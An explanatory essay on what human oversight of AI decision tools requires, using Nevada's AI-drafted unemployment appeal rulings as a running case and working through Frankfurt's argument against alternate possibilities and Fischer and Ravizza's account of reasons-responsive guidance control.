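# Whether human oversight of AI needs the power to change outcomes or only responsiveness to reasons

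## What human oversight is and what it is for

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system in use by a person, the overseer, who should be able to influence what the system does or what follows from it. Overseers work wherever software helps decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis, a job interview or a welfare payment, and legislators increasingly require them. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, developers must design every system that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee it in use. There is much less agreement about what an overseer must be able to do for her presence to be useful. Some hold that she needs the power to change the outcome, others that she needs to decide on the merits, whether or not the outcome depends on her.

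### A referee in Nevada

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state-employed referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written ruling. In March 2026 the state's employment agency was weeks away from handing the drafting to a Google-run AI tool, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The tool processes the hearing record and documents, checks them against Nevada law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes. The referee must then sign off on it.

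The referee's review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, a case takes from ten minutes to several hours, so on the simplest appeals a careful review could take up all the time the tool saves. The contract with Google requires the tool to be right nine times out of ten, as judged by state staff, and the agency wants a slightly better rate. At the contractual minimum, a referee who handles a hundred drafts will see about ten wrong ones.

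Suppose that one of the ten denies benefit to a man who says his employer dismissed him. One question is whether the referee would respond to a difference in the case. If the file held a dismissal letter that the draft left out, would she find it, see that it mattered and refuse to sign? A second question is whether her refusal would change the outcome. The man might receive his money, or a supervisor might reissue the draft unaltered. The tool could plausibly miss such a letter, because in tests on old appeals it failed to gather information from all the documents. It also cited the wrong law at times, though the agency's director, Christopher Sewell, says both faults are fixed.

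On paper, the Nevada referee can change the outcome. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the employment agency's account of the project, promises referees "full authority and accountability" for every final decision. She may approve or edit the draft, and a district court may not substitute its judgement for hers, as Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a law journal's commentary on the scheme, notes. This limit on the court makes an error she misses harder to undo.

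The agency cannot ensure that a referee would decide differently in a different case just by giving her authority. The Fordham commentary mentions scholars who fear that staff will feel pressure to approve rulings too quickly. State senator Skip Daly told The Nevada Independent that people get used to such a tool and then get comfortable with it. These predictions were made before the tool went into regular use, and only the referees' later conduct can confirm them.

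### The vocabulary of oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, "typically with the authority to influence its operations or effects". By this definition, an admissions tutor who checks a program's ranking of university applicants, and may disregard it, is an overseer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, uses the stronger word "ability" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where the overseer has the "ability" to intervene if necessary. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists overriding, suspending or disregarding an output as ways to intervene.

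A person can have the authority to intervene in a system without the ability to do so. A factory worker may have a stop button that does not work, or a clerk may send her objections to an office that ignores them by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options", because the person only seems to influence the system.

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, each of the system's decisions takes effect only after a person, called a reviewer, approves it. Someone who reads an email program's draft reply before pressing send works this way, and so does the Nevada referee. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person, called a monitor, watches and may stop or correct it. A driver does this when she keeps a foot near the brake while the car controls its distance from the traffic ahead. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) counts both arrangements among the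 traditional models of oversight, alongside "human in command", in which people decide whether and how to use a system.

Writers differ on who counts as a "human in the loop." *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law places people in automated decisions, applies the phrase to anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including people who monitor it. The study also warns that the phrase can mislead, because regulators tend to look only at the person at the last step. Designers also shape the result when they choose the training data, as do managers when they buy the system and set the workload.

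A reviewer rubber-stamps a case when they would have approved it whatever its merits. For example, a manager is rubber-stamping if she approves every expense claim that the accounting software has cleared and opens none of them. Her approval rate alone would not prove this, because a careful manager would also approve every claim in a month when all of them were sound. The difference is that the first manager would have approved a false claim too.

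Crootof and colleagues deliberately count a rubber-stamping official as a human in the loop, since laws regularly put people in that position without making sure they can do the job. Other scholars use the term only if the person has some meaningful influence. Usage of "meaningful" and "effective" also varies. In the EDPS paper, oversight is "meaningful" when the overseer's active involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms.

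Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It is especially likely when a system is usually right, because people then have good reason to focus on other tasks. It is one cause of rubber-stamping, but a reviewer who distrusts the software may also sign everything because she has a quota to meet.

### Three purposes

People who call for oversight often want several things from it at once. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people "in control of, and accountable for, AI systems" so that the systems do no harm. This description combines control, accountability and safety as though securing one would secure the others.

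Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), objects to this habit in the debate over AI-enabled weapons, where the usual demand is for "meaningful human control". Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that humans can exert such control in various ways and that workable policy must distinguish between them. According to PRIO's summary (2025), policymakers have to state why they want humans involved, what kind of involvement they seek and what the policy governs before they can work out where to place the person and what information she needs.

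Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop might fill, and some of them would require very little of, for example, a reviewer in a benefits office. She could slow down a system that moves too fast just by working slowly, or help preserve jobs just by being employed. Three purposes require more of her and account for most of the serious demand for oversight: preventing harm, keeping a person answerable, and giving the affected person a human judgement.

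Recent work on human oversight treats preventing harm as its main purpose. Sterz and colleagues take risk mitigation as the main objective and find the same priority in Article 14(2) of the AI Act, under which oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They also set out four conditions for effective oversight, including power over the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. On this view, the overseer is a safety component and can be judged by how well she reduces harm.

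Michigan's experience shows both the appeal of human review and its limits. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag people for fraud, send them questionnaires and, if they did not reply, start taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of these fraud findings to be wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer had taken part. The comparison is rough, since the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, and a check is poor if nearly half the accusations that pass it are false. Still, after a class action the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. According to the EDPS checklist, however, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is not ready for use.

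Another reason people want human oversight is to have somebody who answers for the decision. Answering can mean owing an explanation, being open to moral blame, or paying damages, and a person may be answerable in one of these ways but not the others. Crootof and colleagues trace the demand to a fear that officials will hand hard choices to algorithms to avoid responsibility for the results. They think a reviewer with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision may legitimately bear that responsibility.

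But an organisation can also assign responsibility to someone who had none of these things. M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge" because she absorbs the blame and the legal exposure when something goes wrong, while the people who designed, bought or deployed the system avoid both. Gaube and colleagues consider this the most serious failure of badly designed oversight, because it creates an illusion of control by giving people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it.

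The remaining purpose of oversight concerns the person affected by the decision. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues from human dignity that people should keep the final say, or at least a right of review, over decisions on credit, health care, employment, criminal justice and access to essential services. The worry is that a purely automated decision treats someone only as data. Crootof and colleagues separate two versions of the argument. In the strong version, having a human decide is enough to show respect for the person affected. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky rejects this version as "neo-Luddite". In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find easier to accept, the human matters because she considers circumstances that the data leave out, or hears the person's side and lets him contest the result.

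Accuracy does not settle this matter. A claimant might prefer a human referee to a slightly more accurate machine, and that preference would not be confused. He also has a complaint if a referee signs the ruling without opening his file, even if the ruling is right. On the weaker version of the argument, at least, he was entitled to her attention.

### The question

The condition a person must meet to deserve blame may differ from the one she must meet to protect anyone. We can imagine two different offices handling the earlier case, in which a draft ruling wrongly denies a man benefit.

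In one case, the referee carelessly misreads the evidence in a man's file and signs the denial. She doesn't know that a hidden setting would have made the software issue the denial whatever she did. Her review gave the man no protection, because he would have been denied even if she had read his file perfectly. But the hidden setting does not obviously excuse her. It played no part in her decision, since she didn't know about it and would have signed without it.

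In the other office, the referee's refusal would have been final, but she signs every draft without reading it. She had all the power she needed to protect the man, and he lost his benefit anyway. Most people would readily blame her. It is less clear whether the reason is that she could have stopped the denial or that she signed it without considering whether it was right.

Two candidate answers to the question of what oversight requires grow out of cases like these.

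According to the first candidate, an overseer must have the power to intervene, meaning that she can change the outcome through an action open to her in the time available. The case for this starts from the purpose of a safeguard, which is to change what happens. An overseer who cannot do that is a spectator, however carefully she watches, and holding her accountable for the result looks like using her to absorb the liability.

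The rival answer is that an overseer must be responsive to reasons. The process behind a decision is reasons-responsive if, given sufficient reasons to decide differently, it would recognise them and lead to a different decision in a suitable range of cases. The argument for this view is that approval is supposed to inform the claimant and the public about the merits of a ruling, and a signature does so only if the signer would have withheld it from a bad one. On this view, what she is answerable for need not depend on whether the office would have acted on her refusal, because that is a fact about the office.

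One can consistently hold that human oversight needs both the power to change outcomes and responsiveness to reasons, or that protection requires one and blame the other. The claim about blame is older and more contested, and it depends on whether a person can be morally responsible for what she did when she could not have done anything else.

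## The ability to do otherwise, and Frankfurt's argument that responsibility does not require it

Many people would say that a person is morally responsible for something she did only if she could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt named this claim the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false. Until then, philosophers who disagreed about nearly everything else to do with free will had accepted the principle, and almost nobody had thought it needed defending.

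The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) uses "morally responsible for an act" to mean being a proper object of blame, resentment, praise or respect because of it. "Could have done otherwise" is harder to define. In *Actions, thought-experiments and the 'Principle of alternate possibilities'*, Alvarez (2009) takes it to require only that the agent could have refrained from the action she performed, even if no other action was open to her.

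The ability to do otherwise also has to be one the person can use at the time. A pianist locked in a room without a piano still knows how to play but cannot play now. She has a general ability but lacks what Capes, in *Unavoidable Actions*, calls an "in-the-moment" ability. Some philosophers think responsibility requires only the general kind. Frankfurt's argument does not seem to work against their version of the principle, but their version is much weaker, since by its standard the locked-up pianist is able to play.

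### Why the principle seemed obvious

People who say "I had no choice" or "I couldn't help it" are usually excused if they are believed. In the encyclopedia's example, Kurt steals John's lunch. We would normally blame him, but we would stop if we learned that a bully had forced him to do it or that a neurological disorder had compelled him. Kurt has no alternative in either case, so it is natural to think that this is why he is excused.

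One direct argument for the principle that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise relies on the maxim that "ought" implies "can". If Kristin is blameworthy for robbing a bank, she ought not to have robbed it, and if she ought not to have robbed it, she could have refrained. This argument covers blame but not praise, because someone who does an admirable thing has already acted as she ought. David Widerker, who defends the principle, makes a similar point by imagining the accused asking, "What would you have had me do instead?" If the accuser has no reasonable answer, the blame seems unfair.

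The principle needs one amendment. A man who turns violent when drunk may be unable to stop himself from throwing a punch, but we still blame him because he chose to drink when he could have stayed sober. Defenders therefore accept that an earlier alternative is enough for responsibility, provided that the earlier choice helped put the agent in the state from which he acted.

The principle bears on whether responsibility is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If determinism means that nobody could ever have done otherwise, and the principle is true, then nobody is responsible for anything. Compatibilists, who think responsibility and determinism are compatible, used to answer that people could in some sense have acted differently even if determinism is true. If Frankfurt is right, they no longer need that answer.

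### Jones under threat

Frankfurt begins with coercion, which seems to fit the principle because a coerced person cannot do otherwise and we excuse her. He asks us to imagine that Jones has decided, for his own reasons, to do something. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and Jones does it. Whether he is responsible depends on what moved him to act, and Frankfurt describes three versions of Jones.

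Jones₁ is unreasonable. Once he has decided to do something, he does it regardless of the consequences, and he ignores the threat. He is fully responsible, but he also had alternatives, because the threat would not have stopped him if he had decided on something else. His case is therefore not a counterexample to the principle.

Jones₂ panics, forgets his earlier decision, and acts out of terror alone. He may be responsible for the decision, but not for the act, which he would have performed whatever he had decided.

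Jones₃ takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it if he had needed persuading, but he acts on his original decision, for his original reasons. Frankfurt admits that it would be very hard in practice to know which motive had moved him, but supposes that in this case it is clear. If so, Jones₃ seems as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

Jones₂ and Jones₃ face the same threat, and neither would have resisted it. They differ only in whether the threat explains what they did. Frankfurt concludes that we excuse coerced people because the coercion made them act, not because it left them without an alternative.

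An opponent can still argue that Jones₃ had an alternative, because he could have defied the threat and suffered the penalty, however unreasonable that would have been. Frankfurt changes the example so that this objection no longer applies, without trying to assess its force.

### Jones and Black

In the new example, a man called Black wants Jones₄ to do something. Frankfurt does not say what, but later writers often make it the killing of a man named Smith. Black would rather keep his intentions hidden, so he waits until Jones is about to decide and intervenes only if he can see that Jones will decide against the killing. Black would then make sure that Jones both decided to shoot Smith and did so.

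Frankfurt leaves Black's method open. It could be a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain, and readers may choose whichever method they think would leave Jones unable to do otherwise. Readers who object to a human manipulator may replace Black with a machine or natural forces. In the example, Jones decides to shoot Smith for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes.

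The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. If Black were absent, Jones would be morally responsible for shooting Smith.
2. Because Black is present, Jones cannot avoid deciding to shoot Smith, or shooting him.
3. Black's presence plays no part in bringing about Jones's decision or his act.
4. A fact that plays no part in bringing about an act makes no difference to the agent's responsibility for it.
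5. So Jones is morally responsible for shooting Smith even with Black present (from 1, 3 and 4).
6. So a person can be responsible for an act he could not avoid, and the principle of alternate possibilities is false (from 2 and 5).

Fourth, Frankfurt diagnoses where the principle goes wrong. If we take Black out of the story, Jones does the same thing for the same reasons. His inability to avoid it does not help us understand why he did it or what he might have done in other circumstances, and Frankfurt sees no reason to give it any weight in judging him. He thinks this also accounts for ordinary excuses. When someone says she could not have done otherwise, we assume she is explaining why she acted. If she knew that this was not why, the excuse would be disingenuous.

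Alvarez disagrees about what the principle is for. She thinks an agent's motives, knowledge and provocation determine how responsible he is, but that the question arises only if he could have refrained. Nobody is responsible for having been born blind or British, because nobody had any control over it. A precondition of this sort need not explain the act. Her point weakens the fourth step as a general rule, but it does less to weaken the verdict on Jones, whom most people would blame before hearing any general rule.

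Frankfurt also proposes a replacement for the principle, which is that a person is not responsible for an act if she did it *only* because she could not have done otherwise. He includes "only" because an act can have more than one explanation. Suppose a robber points a gun at a bank cashier who secretly wants the bank to be robbed. She hands over the money partly because the gun leaves her no choice and partly because she wants him to have it. The gun does not fully excuse her. It would excuse a second cashier with the same wish if she were so frightened that the wish played no part in what she did.

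The word "only" also matters for determinism. If determinism leaves nobody an alternative, everyone acts as they do because they could not have done otherwise, and the principle without "only" would excuse them all. With "only", the principle does not excuse people who also acted because they wanted to. Frankfurt says that his principle does not appear to conflict with compatibilism.

### The alternative that remains

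Most critics attack the second step, that Jones could not have avoided what he did. Black has to go by some sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones might have given a different one. In a footnote, Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face has always twitched when he was about to decide one way and never when he was about to decide the other. John Martin Fischer, who sides with Frankfurt, calls these remaining alternatives "flickers of freedom". Vihvelin, in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, reports Fischer's reply that a twitch or a blush is not even an action, so the freedom to produce one cannot be what makes Jones responsible.

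That seems right about twitches, but there are better candidates. Naylor pointed out in 1984 that Jones could have avoided shooting Smith *on his own*, without Black making him do it, and perhaps we blame him for acting on his own. (Peter van Inwagen had made a related argument about the states of affairs that our acts bring about.) Fischer answers that in the alternative Jones does not act at all. He becomes Black's puppet, and it is hard to see how the possibility of becoming a puppet could make anyone responsible for what he does on his own.

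Some defenders reply that the alternative does not have to be an action, because its role is to show that nothing had determined Jones's choice in advance. This is a large concession, since if the alternative matters only as a sign, then responsibility depends on the absence of a determining cause, and the ability to do otherwise only accompanies that absence.

### How Black could know

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet have each raised a dilemma about whether Black's sign guarantees Jones's decision. The dilemma appeals especially to libertarians, who hold that people are sometimes responsible for their choices and that no prior cause determines those choices.

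If the sign guarantees Jones's decision, then something had settled that decision before he made it, and a libertarian will deny that he was responsible for it, whether or not Black is there. As Cohen explains in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, assuming that Jones was responsible begs the question against the libertarian. If the sign only makes the decision likely, Jones could have done otherwise, because he might give the sign Black is hoping for and then decide to spare Smith while Black sits back.

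Frankfurt correctly says in a footnote that the twitch need not itself have been determined by anything earlier. This does not solve the problem, because the dilemma concerns the interval between the twitch and the decision.

Fischer accepts the case in which the sign guarantees Jones's decision, and he grants for the sake of argument that Jones is then not responsible. But he argues that Black is not the reason, because Black removes Jones's alternatives without doing anything to Jones. If determinism excuses Jones, it must therefore do so in some way other than by removing his alternatives. A libertarian can answer that determinism, unlike Black, operates on Jones's actual thinking, and that losing alternatives in that way may still excuse him.

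Derk Pereboom offers an example in which nothing guarantees the decision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a man called Joe is inclined to claim an illegal tax deduction. He will change his mind only if a strong moral reason occurs to him, and even then he might not. It is not determined whether one will occur. A neuroscientist has fitted him with a device that would detect such a reason and make him evade the tax. No such reason occurs to him, so the device stays idle and Joe evades the tax. The device detects something Joe needs before he can decide otherwise, so it can act in time without having to predict his decision. The example avoids the dilemma, though a defender of the principle can ask whether Joe could have thought harder about right and wrong, and whether that would have been a sufficient alternative.

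Vihvelin thinks Frankfurt's followers confuse two kinds of story. In one, Black steps in when Jones *begins* to choose the wrong thing. Stories of this kind can't refute the principle, since Jones is at least able to begin. In the other, Black steps in earlier, on seeing a sign that Jones is going to choose wrongly. According to Alvarez's summary, Vihvelin finds a fallacy here, because even if Black would have made Jones powerless in a situation that never arose, it does not follow that Jones was powerless in his actual situation.

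### Mele and Robb's redesigned case

Mele and Robb (1998), in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases*, construct an example meant to survive the objections of Widerker and Kane. Bob is deliberating about whether to steal a car, and nothing determines how his deliberation will end. Some time earlier, Black started a second process in Bob's brain without Bob's knowledge. This process will cause Bob to decide to steal the car at a particular moment unless he decides to do so on his own at that same moment. Black therefore does not need to watch for a sign of what Bob will decide, or predict his decision. Bob does decide to steal the car through his own deliberation at exactly that moment, and the second process causes nothing.

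Critics of Mele and Robb's case include Ginet and Palmer (2010), in *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case*. One difficulty is what would happen if Bob's own deliberation were heading towards honesty when the time came to decide. Mele and Robb suppose that Black's process has disabled the parts of the brain that Bob would need for any decision other than the one Black wants, which makes it doubtful that his deliberation was ever undetermined. Pereboom compares this to an atom that could swerve at random, except that it is falling down a tube that fits it exactly. It is not clear that the atom's path is still a matter of chance.

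Carlos Moya worries instead that Bob, with those parts of his brain disabled, would have decided to steal the car even if he had learned that it was rigged to kill thieves. Bob therefore does not seem to be in rational control of his decision, and so does not seem clearly responsible for it.

### Whether an unavoidable act is an act

Alvarez attacks an assumption that all these examples share. She starts with the case of a man who went to London by train, and would have gone by coach if he had not taken the train. He would have gone either way, but it does not follow that he could not have avoided going. Similarly, even if Jones would have shot Smith with or without Black's help, it does not follow that Jones could not have avoided shooting him. For that to follow, Black's intervention has to be irresistible.

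But if it is irresistible, Alvarez argues, then what it produces is not an action of Jones's. When an earthquake shakes a man's limbs through the exact movements of a samba, he has not danced. If someone else presses your finger against the trigger, that person has fired the gun. Manipulating the brain fails too, because a decision comes out of a person's reasoning or her response to a situation, and an event that Black sets off in Jones's neurons does not. Threats do leave the person acting, but they fail because they only make the consequences of refusing worse, without making refusal impossible. Someone told to torture a child or see her own child tortured still has a choice, however appalling.

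So on Alvarez's account, Black can make Jones act or make the result unavoidable, but not both. Helen Steward (2022) reaches a similar position in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, where she holds that to act is to use a power one could have left unused.

Capes replies with the example of a mother who runs into a burning house to save her children. She wants to go in, intends to do it at once, and has no motive for holding back. To hold back on purpose, she would need some change in her motivation. If nothing could produce that change in the seconds available, she could not have stayed outside. Yet running in was clearly something she did, intentionally and for a reason.

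Alvarez, who also discusses this example, says that the mother would have stayed out if someone had told her that going in would endanger the children further. Alvarez concludes that the mother had the ability to refrain and lacked only the motive. Capes answers that this establishes only a general ability, like that of a student who would finish his essay if he had a certain library book but cannot finish it tonight because the book is out on loan.

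Capes seems to have the stronger argument here, at least about the ability to do otherwise in the moment. He also suggests a way for Black to intervene without having to produce Jones's action himself. Black can wait until Jones has formed the intention to kill Smith and then, if Jones wavers, shut down whatever in Jones's brain would let him change his mind. Jones would still be carrying out his own plan. But Jones might have avoided forming the intention in the first place, and a defender of the principle can argue that this is why he is responsible.

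Shabo (2011), in *Agency without Avoidability*, raises a problem for libertarians who want to use Alvarez's argument. They believe determinism makes everything we do unavoidable. If nothing unavoidable counts as an act, then nobody in a deterministic world ever acts, which is very hard to believe. If they say instead that determined acts are avoidable, they lose their argument that determinism rules out responsibility. Alvarez does not face this problem because she takes no side on determinism.

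### Where the dispute stands

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus on whether Frankfurt's argument succeeds. By Vihvelin's account, almost all compatibilists think that Frankfurt refuted the principle and most libertarians think he did not. She calls the whole literature "a philosophical dead end", though it has continued to grow. In *Moral Responsibility and the Flicker of Freedom*, Capes (2023) argues that Frankfurt's cases support the principle, because Black reduces Jones's freedom without eliminating it. Capes does defend Frankfurt against Alvarez, since he thinks unavoidable actions are possible, but he thinks Frankfurt's argument fails for other reasons.

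There is wider support for the narrower claim that an agent can be responsible for an act or result he could not prevent, as long as it follows from a choice he was free not to make. Vihvelin asks us to suppose that a man like Black had stood ready to force John Wilkes Booth to kill Lincoln if Booth had changed his mind. Booth could not then have avoided killing Lincoln, but Vihvelin thinks it would be absurd to excuse him, because he could have avoided *choosing* to. Philosophers still disagree about whether responsibility requires the ability to choose otherwise.

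Those who agree with Frankfurt even about the choice must explain what makes Jones responsible, if not the ability to do otherwise. Fischer and Mark Ravizza answer that Jones has "guidance control", which a puppet lacks. The referee is easier to judge than Jones. Her software would have issued the denial anyway, but she could still have refused to sign, so even a defender of the principle can blame her for signing carelessly.

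## Acting from a mechanism that responds to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza published their full account of guidance control in 1998. They explain why Jones had this control when he shot Smith by asking how the process that produced his decision would have responded to different reasons.

### Two cars

*Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) introduces the idea with two cars. In an ordinary car, a driver wants to turn right, so she signals, turns the wheel and goes right. She has *guidance control* because she guides the car to the right, and she also has *regulative control* because she has the power to guide it somewhere else.

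Now suppose the steering is broken, so that the car would take the same path to the right even if the driver tried to turn another way. She doesn't know this. She wants to go right, and the steering works normally as long as she does. She can't make the car go left, so she lacks regulative control over its direction. But she still guides it, which she wouldn't do if she had sneezed and jerked the wheel. A learner in a car with dual controls is in the same position if her instructor would have steered right had she tried to go left.

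Fischer admits that someone might base the driver's responsibility on the fact that she could at least have tried to turn left. He uses Frankfurt's cases, where Black would prevent the agent from even deciding to do otherwise, to argue that responsibility does not require regulative control. He thinks guidance control is the only kind of control it requires, though a responsible person must also know enough about what she is doing.

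Fischer accepts that if people can have guidance control without power over the outcome, the value of that control can't lie in making a difference. He thinks it lies in making a statement, a form of self-expression he compares to writing a sentence in the story of one's life. But a man appealing the loss of his benefit wants the referee to make a difference to the outcome.

### Why the mechanism matters and not the whole person

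Fischer's test for responsibility is whether the mechanism behind an action responds to reasons, rather than the simpler test of whether the person would have acted differently given a good reason. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) shows why. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo. Left alone, he would gladly switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix came in and asked him to. But Jerry Garcia, a benevolent demon, stands by like Black, ready to manipulate him into carrying on. Frank would now play the banjo whatever Hendrix asked, so Frank as a whole no longer responds to reasons. Yet Garcia never has to do anything, and Frank plays for the same reasons he would have had without Garcia.

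Fischer therefore asks about the *mechanism* that actually leads to the action, by which he means roughly the way the decision comes about, not a particular part of the brain. Frank's mechanism is ordinary practical reasoning. To find out whether it responds to reasons, we imagine Hendrix making his request while Frank still reasons in the ordinary way. We can leave Garcia out because Garcia's manipulation would be a different mechanism and plays no part in what Frank does.

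In the same way, we ignore the hidden setting in the referee's software when we ask whether she would have noticed a dismissal letter.

Carolina Sartorio agrees that responsibility depends on the actual causes of an action, but thinks the theory doesn't need mechanisms. According to her, the absence of a reason can be a cause. For example, Frank plays the banjo partly because Hendrix has not asked him to stop, and this fact is part of what actually happened.

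### How responsive the mechanism must be

A mechanism is *strongly* reasons-responsive if it would lead the agent to recognise and act on any sufficient reason to do otherwise. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* points out that this is too demanding a condition for responsibility. People who knowingly do wrong have failed to act on a sufficient reason, so none of them would be responsible.

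A mechanism is *weakly* reasons-responsive if, in at least one possible situation, it leads the agent to do otherwise for a sufficient reason. This condition is too weak, because someone with an insane pattern of responses could meet it.

Fischer and Ravizza settle on *moderate* reasons-responsiveness, which has two parts. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices and actions. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the definitions:

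- A mechanism is *regularly receptive* if there are possible situations in which it operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise and the agent recognises that reason. These situations must also form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
- A mechanism is *weakly reactive* if there is at least one possible situation in which it operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and does otherwise for that reason. The reason need not be a moral one.

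Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the demand for a pattern with a concert ticket. Suppose you buy one for $50, and you would have recognised that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was. Unless you could explain this, something is wrong with the way you recognise reasons, even though you would have recognised one. Fischer and Ravizza imagine interviewing the agent afterwards to see whether she could make sense of her pattern. They allow for some mistakes and leave it to judgement how many are too many.

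They ask less of reactivity because we often blame people for failing to act on reasons they recognise. In the encyclopedia's example, Matilda is enjoying a waltz so much that she would keep dancing even if she heard that her mother was badly hurt, though she would admit that she ought to go and help. Her failure to react does not excuse her. If she could not see that an injured mother was a reason to stop dancing, we would wonder whether she could be blamed at all.

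Another, more controversial reason is Fischer and Ravizza's belief that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. One case is therefore enough to establish the general capacity. They don't believe this about receptivity, since a person may recognise some reasons but not others.

### Five claim files

Suppose the software drafts a ruling denying benefits in each of five appeals, on the ground that the claimant resigned without good cause. In the first, every document supports the draft. In the second, the file contains a dismissal letter that the draft leaves out. The third is like the second, except that the file also contains a signed statement from the employer confirming the letter. In the fourth, the draft relies on a rule that the state has repealed. In the fifth, the claimant speaks little English and had no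 interpreter at his hearing, so he could not give his account. A referee has sufficient reason to refuse every draft except the first.

Here is how four imaginary referees would handle the files:

| File | Ana: receptive and reactive | Bea: receptive only | Cora: reactive only | Dot: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft is correct | Signs | Signs | Signs | Signs |
| 2. Dismissal letter left out | Sees it, refuses | Sees it, signs | Sees it, refuses | Misses it, signs |
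| 3. Letter and employer's statement left out | Sees them, refuses | Sees them, signs | Misses both, signs | Misses both, signs |
| 4. Repealed rule | Sees it, refuses | Sees it, signs | Misses it, signs | Misses it, signs |
| 5. No interpreter | Sees the unfairness, refuses | Sees the unfairness, signs | Misses it, signs | Misses it, signs |

Bea and Dot both sign everything, so a log of their decisions would look the same, even though Bea knows that four of the rulings are wrong.

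Cora is like the concertgoer. She spots a dismissal letter when it is the only evidence and overlooks one when the employer has confirmed it. If she had skipped the third file because it was much longer, her pattern would at least make sense. As it is, her one success gives us little reason to think she understands what a dismissal letter means for a claim.

Ana does not have to be perfect. She could miss the repealed rule now and then and still be regularly receptive.

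Five files aren't enough to show that Bea is completely unreactive. Perhaps she would refuse to sign if she knew that the claimant would lose his home. If her usual way of reasoning would lead her to refuse, her mechanism is weakly reactive, and Fischer and Ravizza would hold her responsible for the bad rulings she signs. That seems right. But a reviewer can then meet their standard without stopping any of the errors that come before her. They designed the standard to identify people who are responsible for what they do, and an office that wants its reviewers to catch mistakes needs a much higher one.

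### Careful reading and habitual clicking

Suppose that Ana reads carefully until three o'clock. She then has twenty drafts left and a quota to meet, so she clicks "approve" on all of them. She would have found the dismissal letter before three, but not after. Two different mechanisms seem to be at work. Before three, she signs partly because of what the file contains, whereas later she signs because another draft has appeared on the screen. If so, her earlier care doesn't make the later signatures responsive to reasons.

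According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fischer and Ravizza imagine a similar case, in which a man called Brown is addicted to a drug named Plezu. He would resist it only if a strong reason gave him "considerably more energy or focus" than he usually has. They conclude that a different mechanism would then be operating, so we could learn nothing from his resistance about the mechanism that normally leads him to take the drug. Similarly, Ana might start reading again if she saw her brother's name on a file. This would not show that her clicking responds to reasons, because she would have switched from clicking to reading.

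A quota does not always change the mechanism. If Ana reads the file, sees the letter and signs anyway to meet her target, she is still weighing reasons but gives the target too much weight. Tiredness does not always change the mechanism either, since it may only make a careful reader slower.

Even if Ana's clicking responds to no reasons, she may still be responsible for what she signs. Fischer and Ravizza allow responsibility to be traced to an earlier choice, as with the man who got drunk and threw a punch. Ana may have decided at three o'clock to stop reading, knowing what might follow. Such a choice is harder to find if her manager gave her more files than anyone could read.

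The philosopher Michael McKenna objects that nothing supports what Fischer and Ravizza say about Brown, since we could just as well say that Brown has a single mechanism that reacts only to strong reasons. Michael Bratman also asked how they tell mechanisms apart. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) admit that they have no well-developed theory of this. They rely on distinctions that seem natural, try to apply them consistently, and ask readers to judge the theory by how well it handles hard cases.

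Ishtiyaque Haji offers a more definite proposal. He would hold fixed the desire that immediately leads to the action, the motivation behind that desire, and the agent's values. A severe addict would then act from a different mechanism than other people do, because the motivation behind her desire is so much stronger. The encyclopedia suggests that Fischer and Ravizza could accept this amendment to their account.

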